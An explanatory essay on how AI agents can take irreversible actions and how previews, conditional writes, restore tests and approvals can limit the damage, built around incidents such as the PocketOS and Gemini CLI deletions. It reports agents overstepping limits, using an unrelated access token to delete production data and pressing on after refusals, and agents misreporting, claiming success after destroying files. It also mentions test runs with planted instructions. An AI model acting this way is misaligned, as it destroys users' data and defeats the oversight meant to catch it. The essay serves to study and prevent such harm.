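Some permission changes can't be fully undone, although an agent can usually change the setting back. An agent that removes its own administrator role no longer has the right to restore it. If an agent gives an outsider access to a folder by mistake, it can withdraw the access later, but the outsider may already have read the files.

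Whether an agent can undo a payment depends on whether it received or sent the money, and on what the reversal costs. A shop's agent that charges a customer twice can refund the second charge, perhaps for a small fee. An agent that transfers money to the wrong bank account needs the recipient or the bank to return it.

According to *POLAR* (2026), an action in classical STRIPS-style planning is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. That is enough for a robot moving boxes, but an agent's actions also affect what people know. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore sets three requirements for exact restoration. The agent must have a full record of the earlier state, it must be able to write that state back without help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state. The untested backup may fail the first requirement, the lost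 administrator role fails the second, and the email fails the third.

They sort actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can meet all three requirements | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget the user has approved in advance |
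| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An agent working alone can't undo actions in either of the last two classes.

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents can call, with AI assistance, and classified 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

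*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversibility ratio for each task and treats it as known before the task begins, because the ratio depends on the tools available. Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests are evidence against this. They typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor. Whether the agent could undo the same action depended on the browser and the page.

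### Acting first and looking afterwards

*Revisable by Design* also distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. A harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the world. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent abandon a failing approach and return to an earlier state while keeping a note on what went wrong. The tool is useful when the harness can restore the environment. If the agent had already emailed a customer, though, rolling back would remove the email from the agent's context but leave it in the customer's inbox.

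The two-part test of a step has the same limit, because the agent can compare the next screen with its prediction only after it clicks.

Public reports suggest that the damage agents do to files is often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the reports described data that the user could not fully recover, 29% described damage that took substantial work to repair, such as restoring from backups, and 31% described damage that was easy to fix. In 68% of the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to report a disaster than a harmless slip, so these figures don't show how often agents destroy data.

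WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises a July 2025 post-mortem by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, of a session with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Gupta had asked the agent to move a folder's contents into a new folder. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as though the folder existed. According to Gupta's analysis, the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist. Each file therefore received the same name and replaced the one before it, so only the last one remained. When Gupta asked the agent to reverse its actions, it tried to recover files from the folder that had never existed.

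Listing the destination before the first move would have revealed the problem. According to Gupta, even a check after the first move would have been early enough, because that move only renamed one file, which the second move then destroyed. An agent that has to repeat a risky action many times can do it once, on the least valuable item, and check the result before continuing.

The agent's false assumption here was about its own previous step and didn't come from a document. The evidence for it is fairly good, although Gupta was the only witness. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to his bug report and to what it calls a purported record of the session.

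### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, reports that the agent, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging (test) environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production data, and Railway's API did not require confirmation.

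When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. This is weak evidence of how the model made the decision, but it fits the events, since the agent was working on staging and deleted production. An unverified assumption about the target was probably one cause. The others were a token with far more access than its purpose required and a deletion that took effect immediately.

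Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the latest backup he could use was three months old. Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

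The two accounts differ on the backups and the token. Crane says Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared together. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Crane says customers could not limit a token's permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the creation process didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

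Neither the agent nor Crane could undo the deletion, because only Railway could restore the data. If the deletion had been made from the dashboard, they could have undone it within 48 hours. A runbook written for the dashboard might correctly describe this grace period, but an agent that carried out the same step through the API would not have had one.

Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so if anything, a correct document went unread in this incident, and no outdated one caused it. An agent can safely take such a warning at face value, because if the warning is outdated, the agent is only more cautious than necessary. It has much more need to verify a promise that a step can be undone, because acting on an outdated promise may destroy the data.

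### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their Amazon cloud spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, several anonymous employees told the newspaper that Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but in this case it had the permissions of an engineer with unusually broad access, so it could proceed without that approval.

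Amazon attributes the event to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. A senior employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

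In both accounts, permissions were too broad. The accounts disagree about whether the agent's choice counts as a cause, and Amazon's published statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted anything. Neither account lists a document as a cause or describes what Kiro believed about the environment. Kiro may have assumed something false, or it may have known what it was deleting and underestimated how long rebuilding would take, so the case is better evidence about approvals than about assumptions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

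### When a check pays

A check takes time and sometimes stops a correct step, so agents shouldn't check every action as carefully as a deletion. Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on six quantities, with all costs in the same unit:

- $p$, the chance that the step is wrong
- $s$, the share of wrong steps that the check catches
- $L$, the loss if the agent carries out a wrong step
- $c$, the cost of making the check
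- $f$, the share of correct steps that the check wrongly stops
- $d$, the cost of each such false alarm

Without the check, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, the agent always pays $c$, still loses $L$ when a wrong step gets through, and pays $d$ when the check stops a correct step. The expected total is:

$$c + p(1-s)L + (1-p)fd$$

The check pays if this total is less than $pL$. Subtracting $p(1-s)L$ from both sides gives:

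$$p \cdot s \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot d$$

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the loss from running the check, including its false alarms. For simplicity, this assumes a wrong step does no harm once the check has caught it.

Suppose, using invented values, that 5% of steps are wrong, and that a check catches 90% of those but also wrongly stops 5% of the correct ones. Each check adds a loss of 0.10, and each false alarm adds a loss of 1. The expected loss from checking a step is then 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.1475. For a step that could lose 2, such as a wrong click in a settings menu, checking prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.09, so the agent should skip the check. For a step that could lose 10,000, checking prevents an expected loss of 450, so the agent should check. The break-even point is a possible loss of about 3.3.

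If the agent can notice a mistake and undo it, $L$ is only the effort required to do so. Otherwise, $L$ is the full damage.

Nobody knows $p$ precisely for a line in an old runbook, but this hardly matters when the loss is large. At a loss of 10,000, the same check is worth running if more than about 1 step in 60,000 is wrong. Measured values of $s$ and $f$ are also scarce. Althoubi's check of shell commands had an $s$ of 0.958 and an $f$ of 0.10, but most of the faulty commands in that test would probably have failed without doing damage even if unchecked. Neither figure applies to a valid command run on the wrong database.

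After the first check, the step with a potential loss of 10,000 still has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 50. A second check with the same properties would cost about 0.15. It would reduce the expected loss to 5, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If the agent confirms a command against the runbook and then against a wiki page that someone copied from the runbook, the second check won't catch anything the first one missed.

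### Confirming the target

The agent should first check the live system to find out exactly what the step will act on. This takes little effort and changes nothing in the system. In the PocketOS case, that would have meant looking up which environments and services used the volume before deleting it. The agent should not rely on the document, a file name or the folder it is working in for the answer.

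Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory instead. If it had first run a listing command on the same unquoted name, it would have seen the home directory's contents.

The agent also needs to confirm what the action will affect. In another report, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. Counting the affected items first is often enough to reveal this kind of mistake. Before running a database command that deletes records, the agent can run a query that counts the records matching the same condition. If it expects 12 and finds 4,000, it should stop.

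Suppose the runbook still lists `./release.sh --clean` as the command for deleting temporary files, but the script now also deletes earlier releases. Confirming the target shows the agent that it is on the right server and in the right folder, but not what the command will delete there. The agent needs to find that out before running the command.

### Previewing the change

Many programs have a dry run, a mode that lists what the program would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete. If `release.sh` has such a mode, the agent can use it and see the old releases in the list. It should take the option's name from the installed version's help text, because a script that ignores unknown options would do an ordinary run if given an outdated `--dry-run`. If the script has no such mode, the agent can read the script instead.

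Terraform, a program that creates and changes servers and databases from configuration files, separates planning a change from making it. The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the existing infrastructure and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. If a small edit requires destroying a database and creating a new one, the plan marks the database for replacement. The agent can save the plan to a file and then apply that file, so Terraform carries out the actions listed in the plan. Terraform rejects the saved plan if someone has used Terraform to change the infrastructure in the meantime, but it may not detect a change made directly in the cloud provider's console.

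A preview covers only the effects its developers thought to include. For example, a Terraform plan shows that a database will be replaced but not how many customers' bookings are in it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that previews any command by running it and storing its changes separately. It shows the agent which files changed and leaves the originals alone until the user accepts the result. The agent can return to an earlier state but can't accept its own changes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed the user less often.

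This approach suits outdated procedures because neither the agent nor the user has to know in advance what the command does. Running `./release.sh --clean` in YoloFS would show which releases the command would delete while leaving the real ones in place. YoloFS only works for files, so it can't hold back the change if the script also removes releases from a public download server. Reading a secret is irreversible too, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

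### Making the change conditional

The state can change after the agent has previewed a step, so the safest check is one that the system makes as it carries out the step. HTTP, the protocol that web services use, has a header for this called If-Match. When a server sends a record, it can include an ETag, a short code that changes whenever the record changes. The agent returns the code in the If-Match header of its request to update or delete the record. If the record still has that code, the server carries out the request. Otherwise it returns the error "412 Precondition Failed" and leaves the record unchanged. A server that doesn't support the header will usually ignore it and carry out the request anyway, so the agent has to confirm first that the service supports it.

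Databases allow the same thing without a special header. For example, a command can tell the database to update invoice 1042 only if its status is still "unpaid". If someone has paid it in the meantime, the command matches no rows and changes nothing.

The `release.sh` script has no such condition, but the agent can get some of the same protection if it deletes only the 12 temporary files listed in the preview, by name, and so leaves alone any file that appeared later.

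A conditional write fails if the record has changed since the agent read it, but it doesn't check whether the agent chose the right record. If the agent has read the wrong customer's record, it has that record's ETag, and the server will delete the record.

### Proving that a restore works

A backup reduces the loss only if someone can restore it. To test this, the agent or a colleague can restore the backup to a separate database, compare the number of records with the original, check that the most recent ones are there, and note how long the restore took. The test also shows whether the agent has permission to restore data. The backup needs to be stored where the planned action can't reach it, because a copy on the same volume may be deleted with the data.

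For smaller changes, the agent can make its own copy first. Waghmare and Sufi's specification lets an agent treat an edit to a private file as restorable if the harness confirms that it has saved the old version. If the copy fails, the edit counts as irreversible again and the harness withholds it.

Even a working restore can do damage if other people have made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file, making a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then undoing the agent's edit:

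| Method of undoing | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left everything in place for a person | Left everything in place for a person |
| Merge, removing only the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Left everything in place for a person |

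The results were the same in all four versions of the file. A similar problem appeared in Git, where the usual way to undo a commit is to remove the most recent one. If a colleague has committed something since, the command removes the colleague's commit from the branch's history and leaves the agent's. The command identifies its target by position, as an edit by line number does. All these tests used small artificial examples, and nobody else was writing while the restore ran, so a busy system could fail in other ways.

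An agent that relies on a backup should notice a mistake quickly. Restoring the backup a minute after a deletion may recover the exact state, but restoring it the next morning may erase a day of other people's work.

### Asking a person

If the loss would be large and the agent is still unsure after the other checks, it should ask someone for approval before it acts. A person may know things that no preview contains, such as a customer's plan to download an old release tomorrow. But approval has its own $s$, $c$ and $f$, like any other check, and its $s$ can be surprisingly low.

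The approver may have read the same wrong document. If a colleague believes that `--clean` deletes temporary files, and the agent asks to run `./release.sh --clean` as the runbook instructs, the colleague will say yes. That approval adds no information, because it repeats the runbook's mistake. The agent has to show the approver evidence from the live system to make the approval an independent check.

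According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. They counted uninformative prompts among the causes of 31 of their 290 reports.

A more common cause, found in 80 reports, was that the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of permission prompts, which can reach the hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve actions because of fatigue and deadline pressure, so their approvals shouldn't count as evidence of what they prefer.

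*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. It also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but interrupted the agent more often too. Watching and interrupting may be a sensible replacement for approving every step when the work is reversible, but it does not protect against a single request that deletes a database, which took nine seconds by Crane's account.

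Frequent prompts are harmful because each one about a trivial action makes the person's approval of important actions less reliable. Suppose that asking a person costs 5 instead of 0.10 and the other values in the formula stay the same. Asking is then worthwhile only if the possible loss is above about 112. If the person is so tired of prompts that they catch 10% of wrong steps instead of 90%, the threshold rises to about 1,010.

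It is hard to design a rule that asks rarely and still catches the dangerous actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, some of which contained planted instructions. They counted how often different rules would have stopped to ask:

| Rule for asking | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
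| Before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with extra caution about sending data out | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule caught all 29 mainly because it treated fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data. Without that choice, the figure was 18 again. The 29 cases were attacks, not mistakes caused by outdated documents, and no person answered the prompts. Still, the results show the burden of prompting, since only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a prompt under the last rule.

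Fewer actions need approval if the service makes them reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deletions, and it protects customers even when an agent ignores its instructions or the approver isn't paying attention. It doesn't help when the harm comes from an outage, as with Kiro, or from leaked information.

The agent also can't be the only one to decide when to ask. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, the instructions went from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. The PocketOS agent also had a written rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Refusals need enforcement too. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued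 with another approach. The harness or the service therefore has to block the action until the approval arrives, and the agent must not be able to supply that approval itself, as it could if confirming only required typing the volume's name.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For the release script, a useful request would be:

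> According to the runbook, `./release.sh --clean` deletes temporary files. The installed script would delete 12 temporary files and all 41 earlier releases from this server. I found no backup of the releases. Should I delete only the temporary files, or do you also want to remove the releases?

A colleague who trusted the runbook would learn from this request that the runbook is wrong. The agent also doesn't need approval for the whole command to finish the original job, since it can delete by name the 12 files the runbook was meant to delete.
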